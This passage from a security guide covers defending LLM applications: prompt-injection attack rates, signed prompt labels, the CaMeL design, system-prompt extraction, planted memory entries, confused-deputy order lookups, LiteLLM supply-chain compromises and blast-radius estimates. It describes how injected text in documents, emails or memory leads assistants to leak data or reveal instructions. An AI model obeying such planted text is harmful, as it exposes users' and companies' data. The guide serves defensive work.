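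Training the model to resist injection has a similar limit. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test of strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about one time in twenty, and an attacker with ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Those figures are a year old, and newer models may resist better, but even a model that fails one time in a thousand is a weak barrier for an assistant that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

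ReLeak gives more recent evidence about a filter in a widely used product, showing that skilled researchers could get past Microsoft's protections in late 2026. It can't give a failure rate, because researchers report the attacks that worked and not every attempt. Zhou and colleagues found a related gap in the literature: researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

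Peh proposes labelling each part of the prompt and signing the labels. The application marks a segment as trusted or untrusted, and computes a signature from the text and its label with a secret key:

σ = Sign(key, H(C ‖ M))

C is the text, M is the label, and C ‖ M is the two joined together. The hash function H turns them into a short fingerprint. An attacker who writes a false "trusted" label can't produce a valid signature for it, so a checking program rejects the prompt before it reaches the model.

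In Peh's test, injection succeeded in 260 of 300 cases without the labels and in none of 300 with them. Even if the cases were independent random samples, zero successes in 300 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%. The test also left out instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the method used in EchoLeak. The signature shows only who supplied a segment. The model still has to follow the rule against obeying untrusted segments, and current models get that rule only from the prompt.

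### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A stricter approach assumes that some injections will succeed and limits what they can cause. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published in 2025. It works as follows:

1. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps and tools needed.
2. A second model reads the emails or documents. It can extract information from them, such as a date, but can't call tools.
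3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against the company's rules. It can block the call or ask the user to approve it.

An employee might ask for yesterday's meeting notes to be sent to a colleague. The program fixes the order of steps before any model reads the notes, so an instruction hidden in them can't add a search for salaries. It could still change the colleague's address if the address came from the notes. The software would then detect that the address came from an untrusted document, and a rule could stop the email.

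This protection reduces the number of tasks the assistant can complete. In the designers' own tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, while a system without the defence completed 84%. The design is a poor fit for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because nobody can write the program before reading the email. Frequent requests for approval may also lead users to click "yes" without reading them.

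CaMeL also can't verify whether a document is true, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from passing on a false refund number from a planted help page.

| Approach | What happens if the model obeys a planted instruction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or trained resistance | The attack continues unless another control stops it | Some harmless text blocked or requests refused |
| Access rights matched to the requester | The attacker gets only what the requester may read | Somebody has to maintain the rights |
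| No outside images, links or requests | The attacker loses the common ways to receive data | Less useful answers |
| CaMeL | The planted text can't add steps, and the software checks each tool call | Fewer completed tasks, more complex software |

A drop of seven percentage points in completed tasks seems acceptable for an assistant that reads employees' email and can send messages. The support assistant needs much less protection because its only tool, the order lookup, can't send or change anything. Checking who owns each order and blocking the ways data can leave through the chat page provide much of the benefit of CaMeL with little loss in completed tasks. The decision would change if the company let the assistant issue refunds or email suppliers.

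### Who may change the system prompt?

A system prompt works as configuration, even though it reads like ordinary writing and a company may let its support or marketing staff edit it as they would a web page. If someone changes "customers have 30 days to return an item" to 300, the next customer gets the new rule, and no program reports an error. Lilli's prompts were writable, so they carried the same risk.

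A team can protect system prompts with the methods it uses for program code. It should keep every version and require a second person to approve each change. The application server needs only read access to the prompt, and withholding write access prevents an intruder who gains only the server's database account from altering it. The server can also compare the prompt's hash with that of the approved version each time it loads the text. If it stores the version number with each conversation, staff can later find every customer who may have received a wrong answer because of a faulty prompt.

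These controls protect the prompt's integrity. Its confidentiality is much harder to protect, because the prompt must be in the model's input to work, and anything in the input can end up in the output. Researchers have described attacks that extract hidden prompts since at least 2022. A filter can check answers for exact copies of the prompt, but it may miss a translation or a summary. Customers can also work out many of the rules by asking questions and noting what the assistant refuses.

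Keeping the prompt secret doesn't stop injection either. Peh's test assumed an attacker who knew roughly how the application built its prompts but hadn't seen the exact system prompt, and 87% of attacks on unprotected prompts still worked. The EchoLeak researchers describe no step that required Copilot's system prompt.

Some secrecy is still reasonable. Zhou and colleagues note that developers increasingly treat their prompts as intellectual property, and a company needn't publish months of work for its competitors. But it should write each prompt assuming that a customer will eventually read it. Passwords and API keys belong in the credential store. A rule such as "give refunds above $500 only to verified customers" belongs in the program that issues refunds, where a user's message can't change it.

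### Conversations as records and as input

The support assistant's conversations are kept in the chat-log store, but they also pass through the model's input. Chat applications normally resend earlier messages with each new question because the model doesn't otherwise have them. Ravia lists the whole chat history among the data that EchoLeak could have exposed. A strict login on the log store wouldn't protect the copy in an active session. The company can reduce that copy by starting each session without old conversations and leaving out order details once the customer moves on to another subject.

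The conversation log needs protection against changes as well as theft. If a customer complains that the assistant promised a refund, the log is the main evidence of what the assistant wrote. The application server should therefore be able to add conversations but not edit or delete them, and a separate account should handle scheduled deletions.

Integrity matters even more when an assistant has a memory, where it saves notes from one conversation to read in later ones. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, from August 2026, covers CoSnitch, another chain of flaws that Varonis found in Copilot. It used malicious links and planted lasting false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has fixed the flaws (CVE-2026-24301). Closing the chat doesn't end this kind of attack, because the planted text can return in the next session.

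A memory is thus both a record and a prompt interface. If the appliance company adds one, it should store the source of each note, let customers see and delete their own notes, and prevent text in outside documents from automatically becoming a note. The memory could share a protect surface with the chat logs, but the application server would need a separate account for the memory, because the server has to read notes during a chat and never needs to read the old logs.

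## How do connected services and credentials widen an attack?

An LLM application depends on other services and authenticates to each one with a service credential. An attacker who steals a credential can do whatever the application could do in that service. In some attacks, the application uses its own credential on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker doesn't need to steal it.

### Which services does a company run, and which does it only trust?

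| Type of service | In the support assistant | Who runs it | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and credential stores | The credential store and the customer login | The company, often on a cloud provider's software | Who may use each credential, how long it lasts, when it stops working |
| Tools the model can call | The order lookup | The company | What the tool can read or change, and for whom |
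| Outside software integrations | None yet; a sales or email service would be one | The supplier | Which accounts and records it may reach |
| Hosting platforms | Rented cloud machines, the outside model provider | The supplier | Settings, accounts and the data it sends |
| Software packages | The gateway program and the code libraries that every component uses | The company runs them, but strangers write them | Which version it installs, when, and on which machine |

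Software packages are easy to leave out of an inventory because they look like part of the company's own system. A package runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it, so anyone who can change the package gets those permissions too.

What an intruder can reach also depends on which side holds the credential. The appliance company holds a key to its model provider, and an intruder at the provider could read the data the company sends there. With an outside integration, the supplier often holds a token for the company's systems, and an intruder at the supplier could use it to read records the company never sent out.

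### The confused deputy problem

A program with broad rights can end up using them for someone who has fewer. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in a 1988 article. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it stored usage statistics, and customers could choose a file for its debugging output. One customer chose the billing file in that folder, which the customer had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it.

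The order lookup can fail in the same way:

1. A customer logs in and asks for the delivery address of order 5002, which belongs to a neighbour.
2. The model's output requests an order lookup for number 5002.
3. The application server logs in to the customer database with its own account, which can read every order.
4. The database accepts the login and returns the neighbour's order.
5. The model puts the address in its answer.

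The customer never had the server's password, so changing it would not help. A filter for prompt injection might not help either, since the question contains no instruction to break a rule. The GitHub agent that revealed private code to a stranger was also a confused deputy. So is a gateway that fetches cloud credentials because a caller supplied the address.

The simplest fix is for the application server to take the customer's number from the login session, never from the model's output, and to search only that customer's orders. This works as long as every developer who adds a tool remembers to do it.

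Row-level security can add a second check in the database by hiding rows that belong to other customers. If a new tool lacks its own check, a query for another customer's rows still returns nothing. But this protection depends on correctly identifying the customer behind each query. If the database relies only on a customer number sent by the application server, an intruder who controls the server can send any number.

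To prevent that, the login system can issue each customer a signed token, which the server passes on to be verified on the database's side. An intruder on the server could then read only the orders of customers who are logged in at the time. This takes more work to build, and it can't cover jobs that run when no customer is present. The first two checks seem enough for a tool that only reads orders, but the signed token would be worth the extra work if the assistant could issue refunds.

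### One unrevoked key at LiteLLM

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system published a version of the gateway that stole users' credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's root-cause analysis, traces the attack to a mistake made five months earlier.

On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. It contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose changes to program code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys that needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting the file did not remove copies that people had already made. The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the platform.

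The platform needed a GitHub token to propose its changes. A token limited to that job would have been enough, but the platform held one from the account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker took it and gained control of every repository. GitHub issues this type of token after a two-factor login and doesn't ask for the second factor again, so the owner's two-factor protection didn't stop the attacker.

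The attacker then worked towards a release:

1. Code that the attacker added to internal repositories made LiteLLM's automated build system hand over the secrets it could read. These included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers.
2. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its package from a different repository. That change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the restriction off.
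3. With one stolen token the attacker started a release, and with another approved it.

Approving a release normally requires a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Keeping the rule might only have slowed the attacker down. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it, although that would have been easier to notice in the logs.

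In its first incident report, LiteLLM said the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". The later analysis casts doubt on their independence, because one token could turn off the approval rules and also led to the other tokens. A team counting its controls should check whether a single account can disable several of them.

### What the malicious release took

The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, for an hour and 44 minutes, according to the times in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Infected Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the gateway, stayed available for almost another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who could remove them. Labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the infected images, so systems that automatically fetched the newest version could install one.

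Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*), or roughly 470 a minute. Many probably came from automated systems, which can download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims is likely to be much lower. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

Microsoft's researchers, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports the same behaviour. According to Cornelißen, who draws on an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, the malware collected:

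- the model-provider keys in the gateway's database
- login details for Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services
- passwords saved in browsers, and tokens for AI coding tools
- environment variables and the secrets of automated build systems
- on cloud machines, the temporary credentials that the machine itself uses to reach other services

It also installed a backdoor, through which the attacker could return.

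If the appliance company had installed this version on its gateway, the attacker would have had the provider key at once. If the ingestion job ran on the same machine, the attacker could also have taken the job's password for the vector database. The job has its own account, but separate accounts give little protection when one machine holds the credentials for all of them. A credential store would not have solved this problem, because the malware could read whatever the store had already given to programs on that machine.

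Martin reports that about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. Wiz said this fitted the pattern of LLMjacking. In August, Microsoft (2026) had described three attacks on AI systems that exposed similar credentials, including provider keys, database connection details and the keys a gateway issues to applications. In one of these, the LiteLLM case, the attacker probably broke in through an exposed gateway, so attackers who get in by different routes seek the same kinds of credentials.

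### The March compromise

Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says they were available for about 40 minutes and that the attack probably came through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. SOCRadar, a security company, traces the attack to a credential that its owner had rotated but not fully revoked. Rotating a credential means issuing a new one, but the old one may still work until someone revokes it.

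Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. SOCRadar gives the second number as about 434,000 files from such pipelines. One pipeline can produce many files, so the number of pipelines may be lower. Both figures describe possible exposure, not confirmed break-ins.

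LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped infection in March because it used fixed versions of its packages. A company might reasonably have switched to that image afterwards, but in October the image was infected too. LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed the October release, so its genuine signature could prove where the release came from but not that it was safe.

In November, LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key and moved to "keyless" signing, which uses short-lived certificates and leaves no stored signing key to steal. But the October attacker had the release system do the signing, and keyless signing alone would probably not have prevented that.

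### When a supplier holds the tokens

Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to answer potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to Salesforce, a service where many companies keep sales and support records. The connection used OAuth, a standard way to give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Salesloft kept the resulting tokens.

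Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's threat intelligence team. Google said more than 700 organisations might be affected. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that the attacker had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The attacker later got into Drift's cloud account and took the tokens from there.

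Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid, so the attacker didn't need to trick the chat assistant. The attacker then searched the exported records for passwords and keys that people had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. A customer that had connected a chat tool to its sales records could therefore lose access keys for systems unrelated to sales or chat.

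The appliance company would face this risk if it replaced its assistant with a finished product and let the supplier read its customer database. It would have less software to maintain, but the safety of its customers' records would also depend on how well the supplier protected its access tokens.

### What three common remedies would have changed

Security guidance often recommends using short-lived tokens, giving each function a separate identity, and revoking credentials quickly. These measures would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others.

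| Case | Short-lived tokens | One identity per function | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's exposed master key | A 90-day key would have expired in August | Little effect on entry to the platform | Cancelling the key in May would have closed this route |
| The GitHub owner's token | Little effect while the attacker could return to the platform for a new one | A token limited to proposing changes could not have turned off release rules | Would have helped only if someone had noticed the theft before 21 October |
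| Credentials stolen from LiteLLM's users | Copies expire, but malware still on the machine can take new ones | Limits what each credential opens, if they are on separate machines | Stops further use of the copies; somebody must also clean the machine |
| The March compromise | Might have made the old credential useless in time | Could have kept a scanner away from publishing rights | Full revocation would have closed the route that SOCRadar describes |
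| Salesloft Drift | Little effect if the thief can renew the tokens | Limits the records that each token opens | Ended this access on 20 August, after the exports |
| The order lookup | No effect | Keeps the tool to order records, but not to one customer's | No effect |

A token stolen at a random point in its life has half its lifetime left on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day one. In October, one-hour tokens stolen while the package was on PyPI would have expired before the tests Wiz saw. But the thief in hrbrmstr's experiment tried stolen keys within ten seconds, so even an hour can be long enough to run models or copy a database.

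Short token lifetimes also offer less protection if a program can renew its tokens unattended. OAuth commonly pairs an access token that expires soon with a refresh token that lasts much longer and can obtain new access tokens. A company may believe that its integration uses one-hour tokens while its supplier stores a refresh token that works for months. In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both access and refresh tokens.

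Separate identities are the most useful of the three against an unnoticed attack, since they limit the damage from the start. The Agent Platform's owner token is the clearest example. The drawback is having more accounts to manage, each with a credential that somebody can forget to revoke.

A team can revoke a leaked credential only if someone knows it has leaked. LiteLLM knew in May but did not finish the revocation. A team can guard against this by trying the old key after revoking or rotating it, and closing the incident only when the service refuses the key. Revoking a key that many programs share stops them all from working at once, which gives staff a reason to delay.

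### Protecting a service that someone else runs

In 2026, the NSA and allied agencies published guidance on AI supply chains that covers data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. A company's AI suppliers include more than its model provider, and it should assess them as it does its other suppliers.

However, an assessment can miss an exposed key that still works. A customer who reviewed LiteLLM over the summer of 2026 would have found that it had rebuilt its release system after March, commissioned an outside audit and started paying for reports of flaws. If asked whether it revoked leaked keys, LiteLLM might well have honestly answered yes, even though the exposed key still worked.

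A company has more control over its own side of the connection than over the supplier's. It can give a supplier access to order dates but not addresses, watch for unusually large exports and practise cutting the supplier off. If cutting off a supplier would stop the business, the company should plan how to operate without it for a few days. For the support assistant, that could mean an order-status page that doesn't need a model.

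The company can also wait until a software release has been public for a day before installing it. This would have avoided both malicious sets of LiteLLM packages, which were gone from PyPI in under two hours, and the infected Docker images, which were gone in less than three. Waiting works only if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime. It also delays security fixes, and a published fix can show attackers how the flaw works. A team could allow exceptions for urgent fixes, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

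LiteLLM runs a private registry that gives organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the company publishes them. This reduces the conflict between waiting and updating, but customers must trust another LiteLLM service. The company's private enterprise release was unaffected in October, which is encouraging, but that is only one incident. Delaying an ordinary gateway update by a day does little harm and would have prevented a serious loss twice in 2026. If criminals are already using a flaw, a team may do better to disconnect the affected feature until it has checked the fix.

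Restricting outgoing connections gives some protection if a bad package gets through. The October malware sent the data it collected to a domain containing LiteLLM's name. A gateway that could contact only the model provider and a few other listed addresses would have blocked that transfer, unless the attacker had sent the data through one of the permitted services.

After the October attack, LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the malicious version on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials were stolen and to change every password and key the computer could reach. A company can do that quickly only if it already has a list of which credentials each machine can use and which systems they open. LiteLLM took two days to correct mistakes in its early status updates, so a customer who waited for the full explanation would have left stolen keys working.

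## How can a team estimate the blast radius of each component?

A team can estimate a component's blast radius by mapping the system, tracing everything an attacker who controls that component could reach, and roughly estimating the loss for each item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests stopping the trace where the attacker would need a new authorisation decision. The radius therefore includes any system the attacker can open with credentials they already have, but stops at a login they can't pass.

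The map takes five steps:

1. List the components, including ones that customers never touch, such as backups and management pages.
2. Draw the transaction flows between them as arrows.
3. Record what each credential can read and change.
4. Add the paths that run through the model's input and output.
5. Starting from each component in turn, trace what an attacker could reach.

### Flows and credentials

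Kulkarni and Roza advise mapping the flows to, from and within each protect surface. The support assistant uses nine connections in its everyday work, but there are others, such as an administrator's login to repair the vector database. Teams often begin with interviews, then check the map against event logs and scans. Logs show only the connections programs have made, but an attacker can use any connection the firewall allows, so the map should also include allowed connections that don't appear in the logs.

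The third step might start like this for the support assistant:

| Credential | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Application server's account on the customer database | Every customer's orders | Nothing |
| Application server's account on the vector database | All passages | Nothing |
| Ingestion job's accounts | Manuals and help pages | Passages in the vector database |
| Gateway's key to the model provider | Model output for any prompt | The company's bill |

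The team should copy these entries from the actual permission settings, because an account can often do more than its owner intended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case, reported by the affected organisation, in which one identity could delete both a production database and its backup, and the organisation lost both.

Some permissions are unnecessary. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) looked for these by removing tools from AI agents in simulated environments and checking whether the agents could still finish their tasks. One assistant with 47 tools used the terminal in 31% of its attempts to find and report a failed software release, so a count of past use would have marked the terminal as necessary. Without it, the assistant read the logs another way and succeeded about as often. A team can run the same test on a copy of its own system.

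### Paths through the model

An ordinary network map leaves out the fourth step because tools connected to a model rarely call each other directly. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) explains that a model or user chooses the order of the tools at run time, and that data can pass between tools through files, shared settings or the conversation.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) handles this by adding an arrow from a document database to an agent whenever the agent retrieves something from it. It also adds arrows for messages between agents. In one example, a text message contains an instruction for an SMS agent to ask a second agent to uninstall an app. The SMS agent passes the request on, so the sender can reach one of the second agent's tools.

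The support assistant's diagram needs an arrow from the vector database to the application server, because a passage that an attacker plants in the database can influence answers and order lookups. The team should mark this arrow as influence rather than access, because the attacker doesn't control the server and can get only what the server will do for the customer in that chat.

The gateway needs a similar arrow. Every model output passes through it, so an intruder there can forge answers and tool requests without prompt injection. The simplest fix for the confused deputy problem is for the application server to take the customer's number from the login session. With that fix, a forged order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders.

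The team starts at the ingestion job and marks everything it can reach directly, then everything those components can reach, until nothing new appears. The job can write to the vector database, passages from that database influence the application server, and the server can look up orders. An intruder who controls the job might therefore affect an order lookup without any credential for the customer database.

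A team can do this on paper for nine components, but larger systems have far too many paths to list by hand. In one test in *SoK* (2026), a review of attack graphs and intrusion detection, a standard tool generated 11,842 attack paths. Using alerts from an intrusion detection system to select the relevant weaknesses cut this to 360. The shorter list is manageable but could miss an attack that nobody has detected. For a first estimate, a team needs to identify only the components an attacker can reach and the easiest route to each.

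### Turning the map into a number

The expected loss from a takeover of component *i* is

B(i) = Σⱼ p(i,j) × L(j).

The sum covers every component *j*, including *i* itself.

- p(i,j) is the chance that an attacker who controls *i* also gains control of *j*, by any route, before somebody stops the attack. For *i* itself it is 1.
- L(j) is the loss if the attacker compromises *j*. It can include investigation, repairs, fines, downtime and lost customers.
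- B(i) is the average total loss once the attacker has *i*. It doesn't include the chance of losing *i* in the first place, which also matters when a team decides what to protect first.

If an attacker has to complete several steps, the team multiplies the chances of success at each step. With a 10% chance of getting from the gateway to the application server and a 50% chance of getting from there to the customer database, the chance of completing both steps is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If a second, independent route has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or about 7%. Two routes that depend on the same stolen password are not independent, so the team should count them as one.

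The losses are hard to estimate too. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, offers a way to rank resources without putting a price on them:

blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. In Muruaga's examples, a customer's personal record scores 0.72, a shared team document 0.40 and a calendar entry 0.14. These weights are defaults that a company can change. A team can use the scores to help rank losses, but can't compare them with the price of a control.

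A team can easily count a loss twice. Suppose the chat logs and the customer database hold the same customers' addresses, and notifying those customers after a breach would cost $200,000. If the team includes that cost in both losses, B is too high whenever one attacker takes both. Similarly, the credential store's own loss should cover only replacing the keys, because the formula already counts the damage in the systems those keys open.

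### The gateway, worked through

The figures in this example are invented, and losses are in thousands of dollars. Suppose the gateway, the application server and the ingestion job share one service credential that opens all the company's internal stores. An intruder in the gateway can use that credential immediately, although an alert or a network rule might stop some attempts. The company then gives each program its own credential with only the permissions it needs, so the intruder would have to break into something else to go further.

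| Component *j* | L(j) | p, shared credential | p × L | p, separate identities | p × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keys, held in the gateway | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| System prompts | 300 | 0.8 | 240 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Vector database | 800 | 0.8 | 640 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Chat logs | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Customer database | 1,500 | 0.5 | 750 | 0.05 | 75 |
| **B(gateway)** | | | **2,230** | | **435** |

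Separate identities cut the expected loss by about 80%, from $2.23 million to $435,000. The provider keys account for $200,000 of both totals, so their share rose from 9% to 46%. Further separation can't reduce that amount because the gateway itself holds the keys, but a spending limit at the provider can.

If the chat-log and customer-database losses both included the same $200,000 cost, the first total would count it twice. Assuming anyone who reached the customer database had also reached the logs, that total would be too high by 0.5 × $200,000, or $100,000, and the corrected total would be $2,130,000.

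The totals are averages, so they don't show the worst case. The chance of losing everything in the table, worth $3.3 million, could be as high as 50% with the shared credential but is at most 5% with separate identities.

The table also includes only stored data and keys. System prompts, customers' questions and order records pass through the gateway, where an intruder can read them whichever credentials the company uses. A team could add this traffic as another row with a chance of 1. If the loss were 100, both totals would rise by 100.

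### Which links do separate identities and networks remove?

Microsegmentation divides networks and identities into small zones so that control of one doesn't give access to the next. According to CISA (2025), this limits an attacker's movement from one system to another, known as lateral movement. The Cloud Security Alliance proposes three separations for LLM deployments.

| Separation | Link it removes in the support assistant | Route that remains |
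|---|---|---|
| Different identities for model serving, data ingestion and vector database management | From the gateway to the vector database through a shared account; from the ingestion job to the database's administrator functions | The ingestion job can still add false passages |
| Different network segments for model APIs and for the programs that prepare embeddings | From the ingestion job directly to the application server, the chat logs and the customer database | Both segments still use the same gateway |
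| Agent identities that can call only the tools they need | From model output to any tool except the order lookup | A forged or injected request can still run the lookup |

Separate identities and separate networks protect against different failures. A stolen password for the vector database is useless on a machine that can't connect to it. A network rule also helps when the database's login check fails, as it did in Milvus. If two programs must connect, though, the network has to allow it, and only their identities limit what each can do.

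The example changed only the identities. Blocking the gateway's connections to the internal stores could lower the 0.1 and 0.05 further, but not to zero, because the gateway still returns model output to the application server.

### How accurate are attack graphs?

An attack graph is a diagram of the steps an attacker could take and the conditions that make each step possible. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, an established attack-graph tool, to applications in which several AI agents work together. Its rules link conditions to the attacks they allow. For example, an attacker can inject instructions if an agent takes users' text, runs on a model with a known weakness and has no input filter.

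The tests covered a trip planner with three agents and an email responder with five. A planted website led the trip planner to send a traveller to an unsafe location. An attacker's emails got the email responder to reveal its instructions and then details of confidential messages.

The graphs included both attacks, but the researchers had written rules for them, so the test doesn't show whether the tool would find an attack that nobody had thought of. Both applications were small and used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The method also scores each goal by its riskiest route, which underestimates the risk when an attacker has several independent routes.

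Luo and colleagues checked their graph against what happened when agents ran. They drew an arrow between two tools when one produced the type of data the other needed, or when text from one tool's output reappeared in the other's input. Across 200 combinations of permissions and starting tools, the graph included 93.8% of what an attacker reached. It also included, on average, 0.7 tools that the attacker didn't reach. In all seven cases it missed, a credential was reworded between one tool and another.

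That is a good result for a simulation, and it suggests a map can be a useful first estimate. Real systems return more varied data than these simulations did, so a map of a real system could miss more. Teams can also use such graphs after an attack. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) used one to trace a tampered message back through a system of three agents.

### The measured effect of microsegmentation

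Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, modelled two real organisations' networks before and after microsegmentation.

| Measure | University, 300 machines | Care organisation, 238 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted connections before | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections after | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
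| Fall in pairs connected by any chain of machines | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Average steps between connected machines after (one before) | 2.14 | 2.17 |

At the university, microsegmentation removed nearly all direct connections between machines, but an attacker could still reach almost the whole network by going through other machines. Shared services such as backup and the staff directory connected to so many machines that they kept most of the network linked. The average risk score fell by only 20% because the machines still had the same software flaws.

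Basta and colleagues worked from firewall rules and, at the university, a scan for software flaws, rather than from attacks on the networks. They assumed that every machine could originally connect to every other, which makes the fall in connections look as large as possible. One of the four authors works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation. The small fall in indirect connections is therefore more convincing than the large fall in direct ones, because it makes the product look less effective.

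The support assistant shows how both results can be true. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) measures segmentation as the share of possible pairs that can't communicate directly. The assistant needs nine of its 36 possible connections, so it would score 75% if the company blocked the rest. But those nine connections still link all nine parts, mostly through the application server. Dube acknowledges that the measure ignores movement in several steps, and describes an earlier measure, LMS, which averages the chance of getting from one machine to another over all pairs. LMS is close to an average of p(i,j), without the losses.

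*Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) tested attacks on a network of three virtual machines. A firewall let Alice reach a server but blocked Bob, so Bob tried to reach it through Alice's machine. The defence, NetZone, attached each user's own access rights to the network traffic, and Bob's data rate to the server fell to zero in all seven attacks. This is direct evidence that a control can stop lateral movement, but the test network was much smaller than most companies' networks.

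Luo and colleagues measured the effect of narrower permissions for AI agents, testing their method on 325 tasks with 160 tools and four models that are now old. They defined blast radius as the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach from the worst starting tool. It fell from 100%, with every tool available, to 15.9%, while task success fell only slightly, from 79.4% to 78.2%. In 486 planted attacks, the share that led to at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%.

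Muruaga blocked dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an outside email. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attack's tool call directly, so the result did not depend on the model resisting the attack. On AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. But the agents' task completion rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. This drop may be larger than Luo and colleagues' because Muruaga blocked combinations that some legitimate tasks need, whereas Luo and colleagues removed tools that their tests had found unnecessary.

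None of these experiments measured the effect of separate networks and identities in a working LLM deployment with a gateway, a vector database and company records. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed systems that combine several LLMs and found no comprehensive zero trust framework for them. The evidence justifies removing unneeded permissions, but it is too limited to support the fall from 0.8 to 0.1 in the gateway example.

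### What the estimate leaves out

The formula treats a compromise as one event with a fixed loss, but the loss from slow corruption of answers grows until someone notices. Suppose a planted passage causes the system to give 20 customers a day bad repair advice, at a cost to the company of $50 per customer. The loss is $3,000 if staff notice after three days and $90,000 if they notice after 90. The team should estimate how long a false answer could go unnoticed and account for that time in L for the vector database and the system prompts.

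Copies of a component's data may also exist outside it. Order records go to the model provider, backups may sit in another account, and a developer may have copied old chats to a laptop for testing. Cutting the gateway off from the chat-log store does not protect those copies. Each copy needs its own place on the map, with any loss they share counted only once.

A map also goes out of date when agents gain tools at run time. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, listed one coding agent's tools from the inside and found that only 30% were visible at the start of a session, so a map made then would have missed most of them. Attacks can also span sessions. Muruaga's system checks combinations only within a session, so it allowed an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in the next. The support assistant has a single fixed tool, but a company whose agents can load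 new ones should restrict those agents to an approved list of tools and repeat the trace whenever the list changes.

Finally, the probabilities are mostly guesses. Some attack graphs attach one to each step, but someone has to supply it. *HAVE* (2026) describes running known attacks against a machine to see whether its defences stop them. A team can do a simple version by trying each credential from the gateway's machine. If the login to the vector database works, p is close to 1, even if the diagram implies a lower value.

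Where the team can't test the chances, it should calculate B for a range of values. If the true chances with separate identities were three times the guesses, B(gateway) would be 905 instead of 435. If the chances with the shared credential were only 0.5 for the first three stores and 0.3 for the customer database, B would be 1,450 instead of 2,230. Separate identities still give a much smaller blast radius, so the company can act on the comparison without trusting either total. If the ranges for two components overlap, the team can't tell from these figures which has the larger blast radius.

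## Which parts should a team protect first?

The part with the largest blast radius isn't always the best place to start, because an attacker may be unlikely to reach it, or the money needed to fix it might prevent more harm elsewhere. A team therefore has to compare specific fixes, such as giving the gateway its own identity, as well as components. To do that, it first needs a list of what the company runs.

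### Start with the inventory

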